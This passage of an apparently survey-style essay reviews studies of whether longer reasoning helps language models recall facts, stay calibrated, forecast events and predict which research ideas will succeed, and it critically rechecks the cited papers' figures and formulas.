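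By this standard, Opus 4's drop in accuracy at counting fruit is good evidence that extra reasoning can do harm, because it occurred when Gema and colleagues raised the reasoning budget. R1's drop from 70% to 30% is weaker evidence, because it appeared only when they ranked reasoning chains by length. Even the controlled setup has flaws, since the models followed the budgets only loosely and a request to "ultrathink" might itself suggest that the question is hard.

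How an experimenter raises the reasoning budget also matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating longer single chains, votes over many samples and searches through partial solutions as different amounts of the same thing. Even with single chains, choosing a higher effort setting differs from forcing a model to continue, which Ghosal and colleagues did.

### Right answers that a model abandons

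Researchers can avoid comparing different chains by following a single chain and checking what the model would answer at each stage. *Thinking Past the Answer* reports that reasoning models often reach the correct answer, keep reasoning, and end up with a wrong one, both on text-only questions and on questions about images. The cause was more often a drifting argument or a reinterpreted image than bad arithmetic, which was rare. Stopping every chain at the best point would have raised accuracy a great deal, but finding that point requires the answer key. Shorter chains in general did not solve the problem, because models abandoned correct answers in those too.

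Models also correct mistakes as they go, so the net effect depends on the balance. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's answers is correct at some point. If it continues, it abandons a share $h$ of the correct answers and corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by

$$c(1-a) - ha$$

which is positive only if $c/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy, continuing helps whenever the model corrects a wrong answer more readily than it abandons a right one. At 95% accuracy, it has to correct wrong answers 19 times as readily. This may be why such a trivial task as counting two fruits exposes overthinking so clearly, since a model that starts near 100% has almost nothing to gain from second thoughts. On an open question, nobody knows $a$.

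### Recalling facts

Unlike a proof, a forgotten fact may not be something a model can work out. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without a search tool on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". A second model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and it disagreed with human markers in two of 300 cases.

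More reasoning barely changed most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but answered about the same share of questions correctly. GPT-5 gained three to five points from low to medium effort on questions that combine several facts, and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by over six points on one set when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but this was because the smaller budget often cut them off before they had finished. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none, but the benefit of adding more levelled off. They explain this with a version of the argument from information theory.

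Longer reasoning changed the models' willingness to answer much more than their knowledge, and the number of wrong answers changed more than the number of right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 points from low to high reasoning effort. Of these new errors, 95.0% were on questions that it had declined to answer at low effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a small model distilled from R1, made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mostly because they declined more often. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier error on SimpleQA, it declined to answer instead of finding the right answer.

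One of gpt-oss-20b's chains shows how a model can become more confident in an answer without new evidence. Asked about an award from an AI society, it first gave the year as "maybe" 2005. It then mentioned a CV and a list of fellows that it could not consult, and ended up "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort, but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. However, the model's chains were more than eight times as long at high effort, so if the chains with wrong answers grew as much as the rest, the wrong answer first appeared about three times as many tokens into the chain. The better evidence is that the model kept returning to the wrong answer after it first appeared, and did so more often in longer chains.

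### Literal readings of "some" and "or"

A verdict also depends on how the model interprets the question, and reasoning can change that interpretation. When someone says "Some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. "Or" often suggests "but not both". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would draw such conclusions about what a speaker believes, and varied only how much the models reasoned.

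Kou and colleagues analysed 40 open models and registered their hypotheses in advance, though several predictions failed. In 30 of the models, reasoning produced more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. Qwen3-32B chose the everyday reading of "some" 51 percentage points less often with reasoning on than with it off. GPT-5 chose it 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Four of the open models moved in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-V4 also chose the everyday reading more often when it reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same on yes-or-no questions, but its shift reversed when the questions had three options.

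The amount of reasoning changed the direction of the effect. With a budget of 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often than without reasoning. At 512 tokens the difference was 5 points, and at 1,024 tokens the model chose it 22 points less often. When Kou and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short and asked for an answer, it tended to accept the everyday reading early on and reject it later. Comparing no reasoning with 128 tokens would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing no reasoning with 1,024 tokens.

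Neither reading is simply a mistake, since a logician may want the literal one. Reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy where meaning depended on the situation, by 17.5 points on a test of indirect answers and 10.7 points on a test of figurative language. But the shift toward the literal reading could matter when a model judges an argument. If an essay claims that some regulations slow innovation, and the model takes this to allow that all of them do, it may look for objections to a claim the author never made. This is a guess, since Kou and colleagues tested short items rather than essays.

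### Confidence on scientific statements, trick questions and images

A model can give a wrong answer and still indicate that the answer is uncertain. To test whether longer reasoning helps models do this, researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, though their methods differ considerably.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports label many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues hid the labels of 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and counted the model as overconfident if its average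 score was above the scientists'.

On the climate statements, the model was 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar test about which substances cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of between five and six points, so the early gain could be chance.

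The result is narrower than the paper's claim that longer reasoning "consistently" impairs calibration. The reported rise in overconfidence stops at a few hundred tokens, and budgets that small left Gemini 2.5 Flash with unfinished reasoning in the study of factual questions. The model also rated the strength of evidence for a claim, not the probability that its own answer was right, and its ratings were too high. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, but it matters for research judgment, where the task is often to judge how well the evidence supports a claim.

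Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool raised its accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than the depth of reasoning. They may well be right, but the reports print each label directly after its statement, so the model could have found the labels by searching.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a theory of why reasoning might inflate confidence. In its commitment model, a language model picks a first hypothesis $h_0$, writes reasoning that tends to support it, and reports a confidence that depends on how consistently the reasoning supports $h_0$. The answer is right if $h_0$ was right, so more reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy.

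The proof has a weak step. As their example of a consistency score, they use the fraction of tokens that support $h_0$, and they argue that this must rise with length because every token depends on $h_0$. If token $t$ supports the hypothesis with probability $s_t$, the expected fraction after $B$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} s_t$$

If $s_t$ is always 0.8, this value is 0.8 after ten tokens or ten thousand. It rises only if later tokens support the hypothesis more often than earlier ones did, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. The mathematical model also assumes that reasoning never changes the answer, so we cannot use it to determine whether reasoning corrects mistakes.

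In their experiment, however, more reasoning reduced overconfidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 47 trick questions, using four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most. The gap between average confidence and accuracy halved, from 49 points to 24.5. These figures imply that average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, much less than accuracy did.

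Hiremath and Hiremath base their case on a different measure, expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into $M$ groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group, ignoring the sign:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{acc} - \text{conf}\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $m$. The inequality holds because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average but not in the sum of absolute values. An overall gap of 0.49 therefore means an error of at least 0.49, but the paper reports 0.044, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Also, only 42% of the responses were usable, and the study never tested its larger model with reasoning.

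The evidence from images and video is stronger. In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, for example, whether a pedestrian will cross the road or whether a meme is hateful. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option, first with reasoning off and then after up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On images, reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 64.8% to above 69.7%. But reasoning worsened the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence, for 10 of 13 models on images and 12 of 13 on video.

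A model's score can easily get worse even as its accuracy rises. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 65% confidence and is right 65% of the time. Lin and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the options, so this model scores 0.455. If reasoning raises its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 99%, its score worsens to 0.588.

The way they measured probabilities probably contributes to this. They sampled one chain per question and read the probabilities at the point where the model gives its answer. If the chain has just concluded that the pedestrian will cross, the model will put nearly all the probability on "yes", even if another chain would have concluded the opposite. The probability then reflects what this chain concluded more than how often such chains are right. Averaging the probabilities from several chains would show some of the missing uncertainty.

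### When more reasoning makes models more cautious

Other researchers have found that longer reasoning reduces overconfidence. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, gave models problems with many solutions, such as listing every possible course timetable without clashes. Models that reasoned briefly typically listed a few solutions and were confident they had found them all, while models that reasoned at length found more and were less confident that their lists were complete.

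Most of this comparison is between different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek R1, so training could explain the difference. But Guan and colleagues also interrupted long chains of reasoning at several points, and saw that a model found more solutions and became less confident with more rounds of reflection. The models with open weights were still badly overconfident. With long reasoning, Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables on average, and its calibration error was 77%.

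A team at Johns Hopkins University varied how many reasoning tokens two 32-billion-parameter models used on 30 competition mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *AI systems develop a sense of their own limitations with more time*, the models became more accurate with more reasoning, and their confidence became a better guide to which problems to leave unanswered. Because the test had only 30 problems, the result needs repeating, but it does not contradict the study of climate statements.

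| Study | Questions | What varied | Measure of confidence | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Strength of scientific evidence | Thinking budget | Average label compared with the scientists' | More overconfident, up to a few hundred tokens |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | Wording of the prompt | Stated probability minus accuracy | Gap halved |
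| Lin and colleagues | Images and video | Reasoning off or on | Probability of each option after one chain | Worse Brier score for most models |
| Guan and colleagues | Puzzles with many solutions | Mostly the model | Stated confidence compared with the share of solutions found | Less overconfident |
| Johns Hopkins team | Competition mathematics | Reasoning tokens | Token probabilities, used to decide whether to answer | Better at declining |

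The conflict largely disappears when we look at confidence and accuracy separately. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it can shrink while confidence rises if accuracy rises faster. This happened on the trick questions, where reasoning exposed the trick. When a model has to recall how scientists rated a claim, reasoning adds little new information, so any rise in confidence increases overconfidence.

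The timetables also differ in that each new solution a model finds shows that its earlier list was incomplete, so searching further should make it more cautious. A model arguing for a single answer may not find anything that counts against it.

Open questions can resemble either situation. A model asked whether it has considered every serious objection to an argument may become more cautious as it finds more objections. A model asked how strong the evidence is for a claim may write several paragraphs supporting the claim and become more certain. No study in the table tested this directly.

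### From marked questions to open ones

The tasks with traps show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often, because Gema and colleagues wrote or chose them to produce that harm after seeing no decline on ordinary arithmetic. Some of the same features are common in open questions, though. A research proposal contains plenty of irrelevant detail, a philosophical argument may resemble a famous one but differ in a crucial premise, and an evaluator can usually think of many considerations that sound important but matter little.

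It is also hard to use questions with known answers to choose a reasoning budget for open ones. Lacombe and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on climate statements with a budget of 64–192 tokens. On the cancer questions, it did best with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as they turned reasoning on. Both tasks ask how strongly experts think the evidence supports a claim, and the researchers needed the answer keys to find out that the best budgets were different.

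The grade predictions suggest a more practical remedy, which is to give the model a few real examples. These kept the models relying on study hours at every length of reasoning. Someone who wants a model to judge research proposals could include past proposals with known results or expert ratings. This might not work as well, because a new proposal is less likely than a new student to have a close match among the earlier examples.

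## Forecasting: questions whose answers arrive later

A forecast of an election or a court ruling cannot be checked until the outcome is known, perhaps a few months later. Like someone judging an argument, the forecaster has to decide which considerations matter, how much weight each deserves and how confident to be. Researchers can have a model make forecasts after reasoning for different lengths of time, then score each forecast against what happened, without asking an expert to rate anything. They can do the same with predictions of how planned experiments will turn out.

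Forecasting only partly resembles judgment on questions that cannot be checked. Forecasts depend on fresh information more than most arguments do, and a single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. If a model gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, the forecast may still have been excellent.

### What a sharper forecast gains or loses

Reasoning often moves a forecast away from 50%. Whether this helps depends on how often such events really happen. If the true rate is $r$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is

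$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = r(1-r) + (p-r)^2$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Suppose a model first says 0.7, thinks for longer and says 0.9:

| Forecast | Expected score if the true rate is 0.7 | Expected score if the true rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

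Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.04 worse on average than a forecast of 0.7 if the true rate is 0.7, and 0.04 better if the true rate is 0.9. The two break even at a true rate of 0.8. One outcome cannot tell us the true rate. Even if it is 0.7, the event happens seven times out of ten, and each time the overconfident forecast gets the better score (0.01 against 0.09). At that rate, it takes more than 80 independent questions for the average loss of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error.

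### Replaying the past without leaking the answers

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test models on events that have already happened. They choose events that occurred after a model's training data ends and let it read only material published by the forecast date, but it is difficult to keep the model from seeing the answers.

Some leaks come from the model's training data. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, asked questions from October 2025 and noticed that the answers from Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to reflect later events. Search engines can also leak outcomes, even with a date filter. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FUTURESIM*, describe an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) that searched for the favourites in an Olympic ski race, with results limited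 to pages dated no later than 30 January 2026. The search engine returned a fan-written page dated 9 January that named the medallists of the February race, presumably because someone had updated the page without its date changing.

A question can also be easier than it looks. One draft question asked which country a health agency would review alongside the United States for measles in April 2026. GPT-5.5 searched the web and concluded that public evidence had pointed to Mexico since November 2025, so Goel and colleagues dropped the question.

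The safest way to keep later information out of a model's search results is to limit searches to a saved collection of documents. Goel and colleagues use 7.36 million news articles, saved as they stood on a known date, and block all other access to the web. Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,100 web pages for each question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, kept live search but added several filters, including a second model that checks for later information. His audit still found such information in about 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters.

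### Five effort settings in FutureSim

Goel and colleagues built FutureSim, an environment that replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. An agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera reports, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister. On each simulated day it can search the news published so far, revise its forecasts and see how earlier questions turned out. It must propose its own answers, up to five per question, and give each a probability.

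The main measure is a variant of the Brier score turned upside down, so that higher is better:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \sum_{o} (p_o - y_o)^2$$

$p_o$ is the probability of answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the agent never named it. A perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. An agent that gave the Seahawks 55%, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10% would have scored 0.725. One that gave the Chiefs 55%, the Bills 20%, the Seahawks 15% and the 49ers 10% would have scored −0.075, which is worse than giving no forecast.

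Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the agent's most probable answer was correct, rose with effort up to the "high" setting. It was about 25% at the highest setting, "xhigh", with no further improvement. The skill score followed the same pattern, with the largest gain between no reasoning and some reasoning. Without reasoning, the skill score was far below zero, although the lack of reasoning reduced accuracy much less.

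That can happen because an agent that names one answer with probability $p$, and is right on a fraction $a$ of questions, has an expected score of $2ap - p^2$. If it is right 20% of the time, it scores 0.04 when it claims 20% confidence and −0.12 when it claims 60%. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore have come from models assigning lower probabilities to much the same answers. Goel and colleagues did observe models using many tokens to choose a probability.

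This is good evidence that a higher effort setting can improve verdicts that nobody can check yet. It doesn't show that thinking caused the improvement, because GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls at high effort, and some of the gain may have come from reading more news.

The supply of news also appears to matter. In another experiment, they ran GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting but added no articles after the first day. Final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when the news kept arriving. The agent kept revising its forecasts and became more confident without new evidence. After three simulated months with the same library, its skill score was below zero, which is worse than if it had made no forecasts. A statistic called the Martingale Score can detect this sort of drift before the outcomes are known.

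### Higher effort on research tasks

FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, reported a less encouraging result in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026). Mühlbacher ran several models on Deep Research Bench, a set of more than 150 web research tasks such as finding a dataset or verifying a claim.

| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task, low to high |
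|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |

The losses are small. Mühlbacher describes GPT-5's loss as a 3-point penalty, but its score fell from 49.6 to 48.1, which is 1.5 points, or about 3% of the original score. On 150 tasks, a drop of 1.5 to 2 points equals two or three tasks, and he gives no margins of error. The figures are better evidence that extra effort helped little than that it did harm.

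Mühlbacher suggests that agents with a larger budget second-guess good findings, pursue marginal sources and hedge straightforward answers. This is plausible, since reasoning models also abandon correct answers on other tasks, but he presents no test of it. Opus 4.5 finished sooner at high effort (375 seconds against 413), which fits poorly with the idea that it was pursuing more sources. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the results, which it cites as the reason for its cheaper default settings.

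The results from Deep Research Bench conflict with FutureSim only to a limited extent. The answers in Deep Research Bench are facts already on the web, so an agent that has found the right page has little left to judge.

### Forecasts that were fixed before the reasoning began

Measuring the effect of reasoning alone requires keeping the evidence the same. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the prompt, usually five news articles, and gave the model no search tool. The model has 32 billion parameters and belongs to a family that the company Eternis trains to forecast using reinforcement learning. It reasoned normally in half of the runs, and in the other half the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block to force it to answer immediately.

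In the main test, 67% of the model's immediate answers matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. On two other sets of questions, drawn from Al Jazeera reports, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence barely changed either. Ranking the questions by its average confidence gave nearly the same order with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order).

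On the remaining third of the questions, reasoning changed the answer, but the new answer was seldom right. Overall accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points on the main test and by less on the other two. If the whole gain came from these questions, accuracy on them rose by about 6 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time, repeated it 72% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining quarter or so of cases.

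Sarfati and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers before it reasoned. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third where the model was most certain, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the least certain third. The articles for the least certain questions rarely contained the correct answer, so the model had little to reason from. A simple classifier that used the spread to decide when to skip reasoning saved 30–47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

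This model was about as confident without reasoning as with it, which is odd given how badly GPT-5.5 did without reasoning in FutureSim. Reinforcement learning on forecasts may have already taught the model to give immediately the probability it would otherwise have reached by reasoning. This would be the kind of distillation that the loop from Go requires. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on the model as it was before its forecasting training.

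The model could make better use of its evidence than it does in its immediate answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate from the internal activations whether a forecast would be right. The classifier's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right about 70% of the time. Longer reasoning had not brought the information in the activations into the model's stated confidence.

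### Instructions to think differently

Developers can also try to improve a model's reasoning by telling it how to think. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, added 37 instructions to a plain request for a probability. They tested each on 100 questions with four models that had no built-in reasoning or search tool. Some instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, others for base rates (how often similar events have happened) or for arguments on both sides.

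Testing 37 useless instructions at the usual 5% threshold would, on average, make about two appear to have an effect by chance. Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for this in their preregistered main analysis and found no instruction that helped. Step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by an estimated 0.011, well within the range of chance. In a simpler secondary analysis, three instructions still made a statistically significant difference after the correction, and two of them were about how often similar events happen.

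Two instructions clearly made forecasts worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts from a prior probability and updates it on the evidence, worsened the score by 0.030. Asking the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one worsened it by 0.033. Both also moved forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 points with the plain request, 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning and 17.5 when the model selected from several forecasts. This shift can't fully explain the worse scores, because step-by-step reasoning increased the distance to 17.2 points with no sign of harm.

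A second experiment combined instructions and added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No combination helped. Across all the prompts, o1 had an average Brier score of 0.216 and GPT-4o had 0.208, so built-in reasoning gave no visible advantage on these questions. All the models were only modestly better than a forecaster who always says 50%, which scores 0.25. The models were given nothing to read about the events, so they may have had too little information to reason about.

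Writing out the reasoning can still help a weak model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, tested GPT-4o-mini with and without a chain of thought as a baseline for their own method. The chain of thought improved the model's average Brier score over four sets of questions from 0.269 to 0.246. But on questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, the score worsened from 0.232 to 0.249.

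### Gathering evidence and thinking about it

Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch designed Bench to the Future 2 to separate research from judgment. It contains 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 on topics such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. In one experiment, each model searched the frozen library before forecasting. In another, it could not search and worked from research summaries that an earlier system had gathered. Every model that had a high-effort setting used it.

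| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with pre-gathered research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but it scored 0.022 worse and fell behind Gemini when both had to use the same summaries. Its lead therefore came largely from finding better evidence. The comparison is imperfect because summaries omit details, and a model limited to a summary can't search for a missing fact when it finds a gap in its argument, as an agent can.

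Other results are consistent with an effect of this size. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 reached 31.2% accuracy when it could search freely the day before each question resolved, about twice its accuracy when given the results of one automatic search. The 8-billion-parameter Eternis model was right 86–94% of the time when its articles mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% of the time when they didn't.

Better thinking about fixed evidence also improved forecasts in one case. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same summaries with a structured prompt full of forecasting advice, and its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.006 to 0.018, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same prompt did not improve Opus's score when Opus did its own research. Gemini may have benefited because, unlike the models in the 2025 prompt study, it had substantial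 evidence to apply the advice to. But the experiment changed the instructions and not the amount of reasoning, so it doesn't show what a larger thinking budget would do.

One question shows how much room there is for improvement. In October 2025, a union of Nigerian university staff began a two-week warning strike, and its president announced that the next phase would be total. Opus gave a 72% chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days before the end of the year. A better system, which combined several agents with other corrections, gave 30%, and no such strike took place. Opus had weighed the available evidence badly, treating a bargaining threat as a commitment even though the union had said at the same press conference that it would meet later to decide.

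Such cases may be a minority even among bad forecasts. Human experts examined 130 of Opus's worst forecasts, chosen by its own scores and by how far it fell behind the better system. They found a significant reasoning error in only 24.

### Averaging several forecasts

Murphy also ran his agent, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to five times on each of 400 questions and averaged the forecasts for each question. Accuracy improved as he averaged more runs, and averaging log-odds instead of probabilities improved it slightly more.

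Averaging removes only the variation between runs, so if a model's forecasts for a question have a standard deviation of 0.094, averaging can improve the expected Brier score by at most 0.094², or about 0.009. These figures were typical for Gemini on prediction-market questions when it kept no structured notes. When Murphy had the agent maintain a written summary of the evidence for and against, along with a current probability, the standard deviation fell to 0.030, so averaging could improve the expected score by less than 0.001. Keeping the notes improved the forecasts of both Gemini models he tested, but not those of GPT-5.4.

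An example from Murphy's paper shows how averaging can hide a good forecast. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It did not, but five runs gave an average probability of 57%. One run reached 65% and stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching, then dropped to 28% at the last step without any new search result. It dropped because the model combined two observations it had already made about the site's old-fashioned map images and concluded that an update would take years. Thinking alone improved this forecast a great deal, but the other four runs missed the insight and kept the average high.

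A further round of reasoning may not recover such insights. In preliminary tests, Murphy gave a model the reasoning from all the runs and let it search further to settle disagreements, but it did worse than the simple average of the runs' forecasts.

Averaging forecasts from different models can help too. On 1,367 questions from Bench to the Future 2, the average forecast of four agents (two built on Opus, one on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4) scored 0.125, while each Opus agent alone scored 0.130. Opus also made eight forecasts for each of 200 questions that Liptay and colleagues chose for their difficulty. On 45% of those questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those events may have been real surprises, but more runs of Opus would not have helped on any of these questions.

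### Machines against human forecasters

The best human forecasters are still ahead of bots, though by less than before. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In May 2026, the professionals still led every individual bot on its leaderboard. Bots do well against ordinary participants. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, a bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions.

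Comparisons with prediction markets are mixed. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 moved toward the right answer before Polymarket did on some questions, including the Super Bowl, but did much worse on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. The comparison covers a handful of markets, and when a test replays past events, there is always some risk that the model has seen leaked information about the outcome.

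Murphy's agent beat a baseline that used the market price for questions that had one and a historical average for the rest. On market questions, where the agent also had access to the price, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. Its clear advantage was on questions about data series, such as whether a share price would be higher in a month, where the baseline had only the historical average.

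## Predicting which research will succeed

When researchers choose one idea over another, they are predicting which will turn out better. If somebody later tries both, the prediction can be scored against the results. Several groups built tests of this kind for language models in 2026. The tests define success differently, for example as a higher benchmark score, a program that passes its tests, or more citations. Two of the groups also varied how much the models reasoned.

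### Pairs of ideas from public leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. A language model found the paper that introduced each method and described the idea without its results, name or date. The model under test reads a benchmark's goal and two such descriptions, then predicts which idea scored higher. One example compares an older statistical method with a neural network for detecting attacks in network traffic.

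To label the pairs, Mule and colleagues converted each benchmark's scores to a common scale. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations, which excludes choices between ideas that perform almost equally well. The main test has 869 pairs, all about language processing. A second has 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis. It uses papers from 2024 or later and has no minimum gap. The third has 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues built for an earlier study.

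Models often favour an option because of its position, so Mule and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction only if it was right both times. Suppose a model knows nothing about the ideas and picks whichever comes first with probability $b$ each time. It is right in both orders with probability

$$b(1-b)$$

The expected score is 25% for a model that tosses a coin, 20% for one that picks the first idea 72% of the time, and 3% for one that picks it 97% of the time. A score far below 25% therefore indicates a strong preference for one position, and a rise toward 25% may only mean that this preference has weakened.

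### What thinking added

| Model and setting | Main test | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain request | 30.0% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to reason | 27.4% | 18.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 57.7% | 42.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 59.6% | 45.3% | not tested |
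| GPT-5, high effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

Mule and colleagues report that thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy on the main test by about five points, but only to chance. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, its accuracy rose 17 points and was still below chance. With thinking, Qwen3 favored one position in the pair less, but these figures don't show that it became better at judging ideas.

Llama's accuracy on the main test fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when it was prompted to reason. Mule and colleagues conclude that asking an ordinary model for a chain of thought can be counterproductive, and they cite a similar finding by Wen and colleagues. However, the same instruction greatly raised Llama's score on the other two tests, in one case to 36.3%, well above chance.

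The main-test totals also don't match the breakdown Mule and colleagues give by the size of the gap between the two ideas, so one or the other must be wrong. Averaging the scores in the breakdown, weighted by the number of pairs, gives Qwen3 20.3% with thinking instead of the reported 25.3%, which would wipe out its gain. It gives Llama 34.4% without reasoning instead of 30.0%, which would more than double its fall.

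GPT-5's results are better evidence, because it scored far above chance at every setting and its breakdown matches its totals. Its accuracy rose by 2.0 points from low to medium effort and by 1.5 from medium to high. The total gain was only 30 of the 869 pairs, and Mule and colleagues give no margin of error for it, but the order of the three settings was the same on the pairs from other fields. GPT-5 may have read some of these papers in training, so longer thinking could have helped it remember results instead of judging ideas. On the 52 pairs from 2025 or later, where memory is less likely to help, it was right on 23 at low effort, 27 at medium and 25 at high, but these are too few pairs to tell whether longer thinking helped its memory or its judgment.

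### Training to answer and training to reason

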